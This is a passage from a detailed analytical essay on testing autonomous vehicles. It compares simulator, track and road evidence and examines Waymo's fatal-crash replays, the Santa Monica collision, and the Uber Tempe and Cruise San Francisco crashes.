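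$$(1-p)^{15} + 15\,p\,(1-p)^{14} = 0.025.$$

The left side is the probability of at most one unsafe run in 15 when each run is unsafe with probability $p$. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the runs as independent, but repeated runs of one case share the same settings. If we count cases instead of runs, one of the five cases that were safe in simulation had an unsafe run on the track, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 72%.

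That unsafe run was in case M3, where the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. In simulation, M3 had the second-largest safety margin of the seven cases, larger than that of S1. The team classed it as marginal only because of the failures near it, and those failures turned out to be a better warning than the margin. The safe cases, S1 and S2, had no unsafe runs, but they had only five runs in total, and one passed by 0.29 metres.

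Simulating first is meant to avoid repeating the safe cases on a track, so track runs reveal wrong "unsafe" results but usually not wrong "safe" ones. Safe results are also far more common. In the experiment, about 26 simulations were unsafe and 1,268 were safe. If the track percentages held for all of them, there would be 16 real failures among the unsafe cases and 85 among the safe ones. At the upper limit of 32%, about 400 of the safe cases would be real failures. These numbers are only illustrative, because the team picked the track cases by hand and took three of the five safe ones from close to failures. But if even 1.3% of the safe results were wrong, the simulator would have missed as many failures as it found.

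### Where the car's behaviour diverged

Some of the disagreement came from the hand-released dummy rather than the simulator. To separate the two, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with good position records, worked out when the dummy had really moved, and simulated each run five more times with that timing.

The Skorokhod distance measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths, in metres and seconds. If two paths are identical except that one is 1 metre off at a single point, or a second late throughout, the distance is 1. Between the car's paths on the track and in simulation, it ranged from 5.05 to 10.88, compared with 1.11 to 3.67 between repeated simulations of the same run. A second measure, which averages the mismatch over the whole path, gave only 0.90 to 1.39 between track and simulation. The paths were similar overall but far apart at their worst moments, which matters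 because a collision can happen in a single moment. The simulated margin was at most 3.45 metres in all seven cases, too small to absorb a deviation of 5 metres. The largest deviation came from the run in which the car hit the dummy.

The team suggests several causes. The simulated laser scanner may return fewer points than the real one, and the rendered camera images differ from real ones. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Apollo ran on different computers in the two settings, which changes its timing. It also would not start from the real car's exact position, so the team moved the simulated car slightly.

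Apollo's records helped explain the six unsafe track runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, including the one from M3, it kept switching between giving way and going first. When a program switches like this, a small difference in timing can decide the outcome, which may be why M3 passed in simulation and in two of its three track runs but not the third.

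Sensor delay can matter more than errors in position. In *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, Wagner, Groh and colleagues replayed a real drive in which another car cut in front of a self-driving prototype at 100 km/h and braked. The real prototype braked in response, but in simulation the same software reacted about a second earlier and changed lane. The real sensors had placed the other car about 1.4 metres too far away, but at that speed such an error explains only 0.05 seconds of the difference. Most of the rest came from a lag in measuring the other car's speed, which the sensors calculate from successive positions. Converting the recording into a consistent scenario removed the lag. The simulated prototype therefore had an extra second, or 28 metres, to react, and its calculated accident risk was less than a tenth of the real prototype's.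 Leaving sensor faults like this lag out of a simulation produces false "safe" results.

Scale models make many more physical runs affordable. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16-scale car on an 11-metre track with a simulated copy, over 642 single laps. Neural networks steered the car using camera images, which the researchers corrupted with effects such as blur, fog and noise. They tried 285 combinations of network, effect and strength in both settings. The outcome was equally severe in 165 of them (58%), worse on the real track in 76 and worse in simulation in 44. Attacks designed to mislead the network showed the opposite bias, with the simulated car doing worse in 16 of 36 combinations and the real car doing worse in none.

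The real car left the road in 25 of the 86 combinations in which the simulated car completed its lap without doing so, or 29% (confidence interval roughly 20% to 40%). A rate near the upper limit for the Fremont experiment is therefore plausible. The comparison is imperfect because running off a track with blurred vision is a different failure from driving at a pedestrian. Stocco and colleagues also trained separate networks on simulated and real images, so some of the disagreement between the two cars may come from the networks.

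The researchers found a way to catch many of the wrong "safe" results with fewer track tests. They measured a network's uncertainty by switching off parts of it at random and checking how much its steering on the same image varied. Track tests of only the 42 combinations with above-median uncertainty would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures.

### Two simulators, two sets of failures

Sorokin and colleagues found that a simple simulator missed most of the failures in a detailed one. Two detailed simulators can also disagree widely. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested a pedestrian warning system in two commercial products, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene simple, with one pedestrian crossing a straight road from the right and no buildings. An evolutionary search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and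 starting point. It ran 40 times in each simulator, for two and a half hours each, and produced 400 scenarios per simulator in which the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian. A scenario counted as a failure if the system had not detected the pedestrian. The researchers then replayed every scenario in the other simulator.

| Original result | Scenarios | Failures when replayed in the other simulator |
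|---|---|---|
| Failure in PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| No failure in PreScan | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Failure in Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| No failure in Pro-SiVIC | 164 | 0 |

Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. The two simulators moved them differently, even on an empty road. In the other 45, there was still a collision or near miss, but the system detected the pedestrian.

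The results would also have led engineers to investigate different faults. In PreScan, most failures occurred at car speeds above about 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed best distinguished failures from other scenarios. The only finding common to both was that the system failed in every scenario above 72 km/h. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator, but without road data their experiment cannot show which of the two is closer to reality.

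*Two is Better Than One* (2023) tests a lane-keeping program in two general-purpose simulators and gives priority to failures that occur in both. The pair predicted failures better than either simulator alone, but the predictions were compared with a third simulation, a digital copy of a particular car. The reason for combining simulators, according to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), is that a result is more reliable when they agree.

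Keeping only the failures that occur in both simulators is a good way to filter out false alarms, but it risks discarding real failures. If engineers in the pedestrian study had kept only the PreScan failures that recurred in Pro-SiVIC, they would have discarded 151 of 229 without knowing how many were real. Where a missed failure could kill someone, a failure in either simulator is a reason to investigate. Passing in both simulators is still weak evidence of safety if both leave out the same thing, such as the sensor lag in the cut-in test.

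### Different results from the same test

A simulator can also give different results when the same test is repeated. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran randomly generated tests ten times each in five set-ups, using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. They generated 1,000 tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for the slowest. In one test, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another. In the three CARLA set-ups, 4% to 6% of tests passed the requirement to keep a safe distance from other vehicles in some runs and failed it in others. In one BeamNG set-up, 74% did. In a simpler BeamNG set-up, which tested only lane-keeping, about 1% of tests had inconsistent results.

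Discarding the unstable tests would be a mistake. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 of them and found only one with a physically impossible event, in which the street vanished. The others showed either erratic control by the driving program or small, believable differences. A test that fails one run in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single run and a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. In one CARLA set-up, running every test ten times and keeping the worst result revealed 66 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle, compared with 19 when each test was run once.

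The cause may lie in the simulator, the driving program or the link between them. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn controlled the driving program's randomness to isolate the simulator's contribution. They ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and in 31.3% of them the number of violations changed between runs. At one four-way stop, the car crossed safely in one run, got stuck facing another car in a second and collided with it in a third. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave consistent results in all its scenarios. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel computation among the causes of such instability.

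A simulator can produce the same wrong result every time, so consistency does not make it valid. Track results also vary. In M2, the smallest distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres over five track runs. It is therefore better to compare the spread of results in simulation with the spread on the track. The original labels in the Fremont experiment came from one simulated run per case, so M3 might have failed in simulation too if the team had repeated it.

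### Simulators built from recordings

Networks that steer by camera can fail in a simulator just because its images look different from the real ones they were trained on. Newer simulators therefore reconstruct scenes from recordings of real streets. Many use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of soft-edged coloured blobs, fits them to photographs and renders the scene from other viewpoints.

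*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated driving on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. A neural network steered a research car along the real street at 20 km/h and completed the route in all three attempts. In an ordinary CARLA model of the street, the same network failed all three times, after 20% to 23% of the route. It completed all three runs when Gaussian splatting supplied the camera images instead.

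That is a clear improvement in avoiding false alarms, though three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 71%. The paths still differed. The real car never left the driving corridor, but in the reconstruction 67.3% of the recorded positions lay outside it, by about half a metre on average, which matters on a street narrowed by parked cars. Because the real car never failed, the experiment provides no evidence about whether the reconstruction would miss a real failure.

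*DecoupleGS* (2026) compares four simulators by giving the driving program UniAD either real images or rendered versions of them. With real images, the shortest time to collision in its planned driving was 3.5 seconds. With rendered images, it ranged from 2.4 to 3.3 seconds, so all four simulators made the program appear more dangerous than it was. The program only planned a path and did not drive it, so errors could not build up over time.

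*FlowSim* (2026) points out a weakness of reconstructions that is particularly serious for adversarial testing. Developers fit each reconstruction to images recorded along one path, so when the simulated car leaves that path, the simulator has to extrapolate views that no camera recorded. A car that swerves or skids towards a crash may be far from the path of a safe recorded drive, so the images are likely to be least reliable when the test matters most. Instead of rendering images, *FlowSim* predicts the internal representation that a driving program would compute from them. That removes the visual errors but leaves the part of the program that interprets images untested during the simulated steps.

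### What a dummy cannot do

A test track provides real cameras, brakes and tyres, but the pedestrian is still artificial. The dummy is designed to look like a person to the car's sensors, but it only follows its programmed movement. A person who sees a car inching forward might step back, wave it on or run. A real person might have escaped the collision in F1, or taken fright and run into the car's path in one of the 17 safe runs.

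This also makes Apollo's prediction error harder to interpret. Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The dummy could not do that, but some people would have. A track test can show that a prediction was wrong about the dummy, but not how often it would be wrong about people. The scale-model track had no pedestrians, and the Munich reconstruction contained only parked cars.

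Testers also cannot stage an impact with a real person. The collision in F1 shows that the car would have hit someone, but not how badly it would have hurt them, so estimates of harm depend on injury models and replays of past fatal crashes.

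## Fatal crashes replayed with a self-driving car

Engineers can reconstruct a fatal crash in a simulator, replace one of the vehicles with a self-driving car and calculate what would have happened. Researchers call this counterfactual simulation. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of whom worked for Waymo, applied it to ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where the company's robotaxis carry passengers.

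### From police files to simulated crashes

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017, and Waymo obtained files on 92 of them. A file could include a police report, diagrams, photographs, witness statements and data from a vehicle's own recorder. Waymo excluded one case because the road had changed too much since the crash. For the other 91, an outside engineering firm worked out everyone's speed and path. Its engineers did not know who would use the results or why.

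Waymo's software drives a passenger car, so the team did not use it to replace pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or lorry drivers. It also excluded crashes on roads that Waymo had no usable map of and on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers, whom the team replaced one at a time. Fifty-two were initiators, who made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light or turning left in front of oncoming traffic. The other 39 were responders, who had to react to someone else's move.

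The team shifted the timing of Waymo's car so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Without this change, the car could avoid a crash by luck. For example, if the original driver was 20 mph over the limit when another car pulled out, Waymo's car would reach the junction later because it keeps to the limit. Each run began before the other road user came within range of the car's sensors, and from then on the software drove as it normally would. The other road user followed a fixed path and never braked or swerved to avoid the car. The team ran every case five times and kept the worst result, but whether a crash occurred never varied between runs of the same case.

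| Role of the replaced driver | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The paper contains a few minor errors, none of which changes the results in the table. Waymo's car avoided 20 of the 32 responder crashes (62.5%) without emergency braking or steering, but the discussion gives the share as 61% in one place. The caption of one chart swaps the numbers of initiators and responders. The discussion also lists head-on crashes among those the car failed to avoid, although the car avoided all of them.

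In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind, which a driver in front can do little to prevent. The four less severe crashes all involved someone turning left across the car's path at the last moment. In the best of them, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst, where the person turning was a motorcyclist, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) told the public that the simulated car avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which it was struck from behind. That is accurate, but the crashes counted as mitigated include the motorcyclist's, which still carried an estimated 37% risk of serious injury.

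The perfect score in the initiator role is unsurprising, because the human initiators had run red lights, misjudged gaps in traffic or drifted off the road, and a car built to obey signals and stay in its lane was unlikely to do the same. Removing those mistakes would save lives. But the files contain only crashes that people started, and a self-driving car may start crashes in ways that people do not. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such failures to Waymo's other tests.

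The responder role is a harder test. It included ten pedestrians, nine crossing the road without right of way and one jogging along it, and the car avoided all ten. Even if the simulations were perfectly valid, ten successes out of ten would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### What no one can check

A small error in a reconstruction can change the outcome. Suppose Waymo's car is doing 40 mph when another car turns and blocks its lane 31 metres ahead. If Waymo's car starts to brake after 0.6 seconds and slows by 8 metres per second every second, it stops just short. If the other car really turned a third of a second later, the gap was only 25 metres, and Waymo's car hits it at about 21 mph. Police files seldom establish the timing of a turn that precisely. Scanlon and colleagues note that Waymo's car only narrowly avoided some of the junction crashes in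 simulation. They simulated only one version of each crash, except where the timing of a traffic light was unknown, and left it to later work to vary the uncertain speeds and positions.

The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic. A van in the next lane might have hidden the turning car or the pedestrian, but in the simulation only fixed objects such as buildings and trees could block the view. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, so the tests could not show what happens when sensors perform worse than that. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company checks parts of its simulator against closed-course tests, for example to confirm that the simulated car brakes like the real one. Such tests can validate how the simulated car behaves in a crash, but not how the other person does.

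A person who meets a different car may behave differently. A driver may have turned left because the oncoming car looked far enough away, without realising that it was speeding. The same driver might have got across safely if the car had been travelling at the legal speed. People may also misread a driverless car and make moves they would not make in front of a human driver.

Keeping the other person from reacting usually makes the test harder for Waymo's car, because real drivers often brake or swerve before an impact. But it can also make the test easier. In one head-on case, the car avoided the collision by shifting right within its lane, and a real driver who noticed the danger at the last second might have swerved into its new path.

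Waymo had already faced this problem in its road tests. When a safety driver took over from the software, the company simulated what would have happened if the driver had not. Of the 47 collisions and other contacts it reported for 2019, 29 took place only in simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cautions that such simulations predict what could have happened but cannot show definitively what would have.

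### From impact speed to injury

When a crash still happened in simulation, Scanlon and colleagues estimated the risk of serious injury rather than death. They explain that deaths are too rare and too often have unusual causes, and that a victim's earlier health can decide the outcome. So although every original crash was fatal, the study does not show whether anyone would have died in the four that became less severe.

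For people inside a vehicle, the estimate depends mainly on how much the impact changes the vehicle's velocity and on the direction of the force. A side impact is more dangerous than a frontal one with the same change of speed. For pedestrians, it depends on the speed of the car. Researchers fit a curve to records of past victims and read the risk from it. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander published a well-known curve for the death of adult pedestrians in 2009, based on German accident records:

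$$P(\text{death}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,6.9 - 0.090\,v}},$$

where $v$ is the impact speed in kilometres per hour. The risk is 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 and 57% at 80.

Older curves gave much higher risks, mainly because severe accidents were over-represented in the records behind them. The estimated risk therefore depends on which victims the researchers had data on. An average curve for adults also does not apply to a small child, and it understates the danger to a frail 85-year-old. Where accident records are scarce, injury researchers also use crash-test dummies and donated bodies. A dummy measures forces but does not get injured, and a test on a dead body can show when a bone breaks but not whether a living patient would have recovered.

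These weaknesses matter less when comparing two impacts on the same person that differ only in speed. The slower impact is almost certainly less harmful, even if the curve gets the size of the difference wrong.

### A driver who never looks away

Police reported that many of the human drivers in the Chandler files were impaired, so comparing a self-driving car with them is a low standard. Waymo therefore built a tougher benchmark called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). It models a sober driver who always watches the danger, which no real driver does so consistently.

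A fixed reaction time would not work for such a model, because people respond faster when a danger develops faster. In Waymo's model, the driver begins with an expectation, for instance that the car ahead will keep moving. Evidence against it builds up until the driver acts. To fit the model, analysts watched recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. They marked the first surprising sign, such as an unexpected brake light, and the moment when the danger had become clear. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, $r$. For rear-end conflicts, Waymo's researchers used 36 events from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their own driving, and obtained a response time in seconds of

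$$T = 0.63 + 0.47\,r.$$

The modelled driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once, and in 1.57 seconds if it takes two seconds to become clear. Both times run from the first surprising sign and include moving a foot to the brake. Among real drivers, the correlation between response time and ramp-up time (how long the danger takes to become clear) was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for only about 30% of the variation in response time. The benchmark leaves out the rest by giving every driver the response time on the fitted line. Waymo has fitted similar models for other kinds of conflict.

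Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, put this driver into the Chandler crashes. They used the 16 responder cases in which Waymo's car had needed emergency braking or steering:

| | Waymo's car | Modelled attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

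Waymo's car and the modelled driver both avoided every crash with a pedestrian, a cyclist or a head-on vehicle, so the whole difference between them came from cars and motorcycles turning left at junctions. That difference was small, at two crashes out of 16, but Waymo's car had the lower injury risk in all six cases where the modelled driver crashed, mainly because it responded earlier. The comparison dates from 2022, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) have since published it with the same figures through SAE International, an engineering society.

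The benchmark covers only the emergency. Until it begins, the modelled driver has the same speed and position as Waymo's car. In one crash, this made the model do worse than the original human, who had been driving just below the speed limit. The model approached at the limit because Waymo's car did, and it did not brake in time to slow down at all. The model also leaves out the caution that a good driver shows near a parked van or a blind corner. The benchmark can therefore show that Waymo's car reacts better than an attentive person, but not that it drives more carefully.

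To test whether the model reacts as people do, Waymo's researchers compared the rear-end version with average response times from four driving-simulator experiments. A stricter method is to put a model into real near-crashes. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) did this in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* with two models that a United Nations regulation presents as examples of a "competent and careful" driver. They took 38 recordings of a car cutting in abruptly, removed the real driver's braking and let each model respond instead. One model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three events where the drivers had not. The other braked much earlier than the drivers had.

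Neither is Waymo's model. Drivers in near-crashes may also be quicker than average, because slower ones would have crashed. But the experiment shows that a reasonable-looking model of a good driver can be wrong in either direction. A similar outside test of Waymo's model would be useful.

### A child near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 in the morning, five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road from behind the large SUV ahead of that vehicle. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph, below the 25 mph limit. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

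Waymo defends the car by comparing it with a hypothetical human driver. *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. Based on the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The post does not name the model or give a margin of error, but the description fits NIEON.

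A simple calculation shows how much depends on the model's reaction time. A car that approaches at speed $v_0$ and brakes at a constant rate $b$ over a distance $s$ hits at a speed $v$ given by

$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2bs.$$

With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. At 17 mph a car covers the 2-metre difference in 0.26 seconds. Waymo's claim therefore amounts to an estimate that an attentive person would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than its car. That is a believable advantage for a computer, but it is a small interval to estimate from a model of human behaviour. The two analysts who marked the recordings for the rear-end model discussed their disagreements only when their timings differed by at least 0.3 seconds.

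A fatal injury was unlikely in either version. The German curve gives an adult a 0.2% risk of death at 6 mph and 0.8% at 14 mph, but neither figure is reliable for a nine-year-old.

The critics object to what happened before the girl appeared. Philip Koopman told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful human would have avoided the emergency by adjusting to the chaos of the school drop-off or taking another route. NHTSA, which opened an investigation, noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that calling a crash unavoidable is unconvincing if a competent driver would have responded to those signs of risk. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video so people could see what the girl was doing before she emerged.

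If Waymo used NIEON, its comparison cannot answer this objection, because the modelled human also arrives at 17 mph. The equation suggests that the approach speed mattered. Had the car started braking at the same spot, it would have stopped before reaching her from any speed below

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph},$$

whatever the braking rate. According to the NTSB, a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. A driver who kept to 15 mph for those 40 feet might not have touched her. This calculation is a counterfactual too, with the same weakness as Waymo's, since a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out. When it released these facts in March 2026, the NTSB had not yet determined the cause.

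### The record on the road

Crash rates from real driving can be compared without assuming what one person would have done in one crash. The main peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles. Waymo's rates were lower, by a statistically significant amount, for crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag and crashes with a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

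The junction figure fits the Chandler simulations, in which most of the avoided crashes also happened at junctions. It is the best available sign that those simulations got the direction of the effect right. It does not confirm the outcome of any particular replay, and the same company produced both studies. The evidence of a benefit is now strong for injuries in general. For serious injuries, a benefit is fairly clear, but its size is less certain because the estimate rests on very few Waymo crashes.

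Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. By the rule of three, even 200 million miles without a death would not show that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate. The national death rate is also a rough standard, because Waymo's fleet drives mostly in cities.

The injury figures also cannot substitute for death figures, because fatal crashes involve higher speeds and more pedestrians and motorcyclists. A car that prevents nearly all minor collisions could still have a rare fault that kills people, and that fault would hardly change its injury rate.

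### Generated elephants and real school buses

Replays can test only dangers that someone has already recorded. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator meant to go beyond those recordings. A world model is a neural network that generates a scene and updates it in response to what happens in it. Waymo (2026) built its model by adapting Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to driving. It can start from a real recording and then generate new camera images and laser measurements, so the car under test can leave the recorded path. It can also create events that the fleet has almost no chance of recording often, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

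Other simulated scenes include a flooded residential area and snow on a tropical road lined with palm trees. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* explains that these scenes draw largely on what Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, whereas most driving simulators learn only from a company's own cars. Further training taught the system to turn this knowledge into the laser measurements that Waymo's sensors would produce.

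Engineers can compare the generated measurements of an ordinary street with real recordings that the program has not seen, but they have no such recordings of an elephant in front of a Waymo car. A video shows what an elephant looks like but contains no laser reflections from its skin, so the program has to extrapolate those from other objects. The simulated elephant's reaction to the car is also a guess.

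A tornado is even harder to simulate. Dust, rain and debris would scatter the laser light, the wind would push the car sideways, and other drivers would do things that few people have filmed. Engineers could partly check the program by withholding recordings of something rare but real, such as loose horses, and testing how well it predicts them. Good results with horses would make the simulated elephant more believable but would not validate it.

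Generated scenes can still help engineers find faults. If the software fails to slow down for an elephant, they can look for the cause and test the repair on a real obstacle of similar size. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. Nobody knows how likely each scene is, so engineers cannot use the results to estimate a failure rate.

Waymo's cars have also had trouble with a common situation. In Atlanta and Austin they drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025 and said the corrected version had already reached every car by 17 November. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. Most of the reported incidents happened after the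 correction date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Waymo presumably tested the correction before calling it complete, so those tests either missed the remaining failures or underestimated how often they occurred. In its recall filing, the company reported no collisions with children or anyone else. Replaying fatal crashes could not have revealed this fault, because there is no crash to replay when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

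## Two self-driving accidents: time to detect and time to recover

Waymo's defence of its car in Santa Monica depends on about a quarter of a second of reaction time. Investigators of two earlier accidents published almost moment-by-moment data from the cars, which show how delays much longer than that arise. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car's radar detected a pedestrian more than four seconds before its software determined that a collision was imminent. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, then set off again with her underneath.

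### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The approaching car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving program, and a test operator sat behind the wheel. The woman died at the scene. In NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators list what the program made of her:

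| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Program's interpretation or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, standing still |
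| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator turns the steering wheel |

Radar detected the woman from 350 feet away, and the program tracked her until the impact. But each time the program reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no known movement. When a classification lasted long enough for the program to predict a path, the predicted path ran along the lane, as the paths of vehicles and bicycles usually do. Her earlier positions would have shown her walking steadily across the road.

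Uber had not programmed the car to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Such crossings were foreseeable, since the company trained its operators to watch for them and the operators saw them routinely. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

The program detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared the car would brake hard for dangers that did not exist. The delay gave the program time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the program did not alert the operator when the delay began. If a collision was still avoidable afterwards, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

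The operator, who was supposed to be the safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving program as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also noted that people are very poor at watching for failures in automation, and are less likely to detect failures when they are rare. A safer driving program can therefore make its human supervisor slower to notice a failure.

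### How much delay the car could afford

Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$ towards a pedestrian at distance $D$ and can slow by $b$ metres per second every second. It needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so the longest delay it can afford before braking is

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{D - v^2/2b}{v}.$$

At the first radar return, $v$ was 19.8 metres per second and $D$ was 107 metres. Uber limited automatic braking to $b = 7$, at which the car needed 28 metres to stop. The longest delay that would still have let the car stop in time was therefore about 4.0 seconds, but the program took 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger. Using the impact speed of 39 mph (17.4 metres per second) instead would give a stopping distance of 22 metres and a maximum delay of 4.9 seconds, which would wrongly suggest that the program had recognised the danger in time.

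The car actually had less time to start braking, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Deceleration could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum permitted braking took 1.4 seconds. With that limit, the car needed 41 metres to stop and could delay braking by at most 3.3 seconds and still stop in time.

The NTSB puts the maximum allowable delay before braking at 3.5 seconds, although it assumes harder braking, at 0.92 times gravity. It appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car would need to stop from the full 5.6 seconds. This method is cautious because a car takes longer to arrive when it is braking.

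By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and needed nearly 27 metres to stop at Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. Braking that hard immediately would still have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. On the German injury curve in the previous section, that lowers the average adult's risk of death from about 22% to about 1%. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so removing the one-second suppression alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

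The XC90 comes with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's program was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, in 20 versions with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The car braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 versions it avoided the woman, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

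Volvo's replays assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. They also seem to have overestimated the braking. According to the NTSB, the system worked at speeds of up to 43 mph and could slow the car by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, but in the three replays that ended in a collision, it slowed the car by more than 33 mph. A physical test supports the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a standard XC90 at the speed of the crash towards a dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

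Uber also replayed the crash using software from September 2018. That version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had revised the software after the crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar danger.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The company had commissioned both. The robotaxi had no passengers and no operator on board. A pedestrian crossed its lane against a red signal, then stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her back into the robotaxi's path. Exponent measured time from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

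| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's program sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again in order to pull over |
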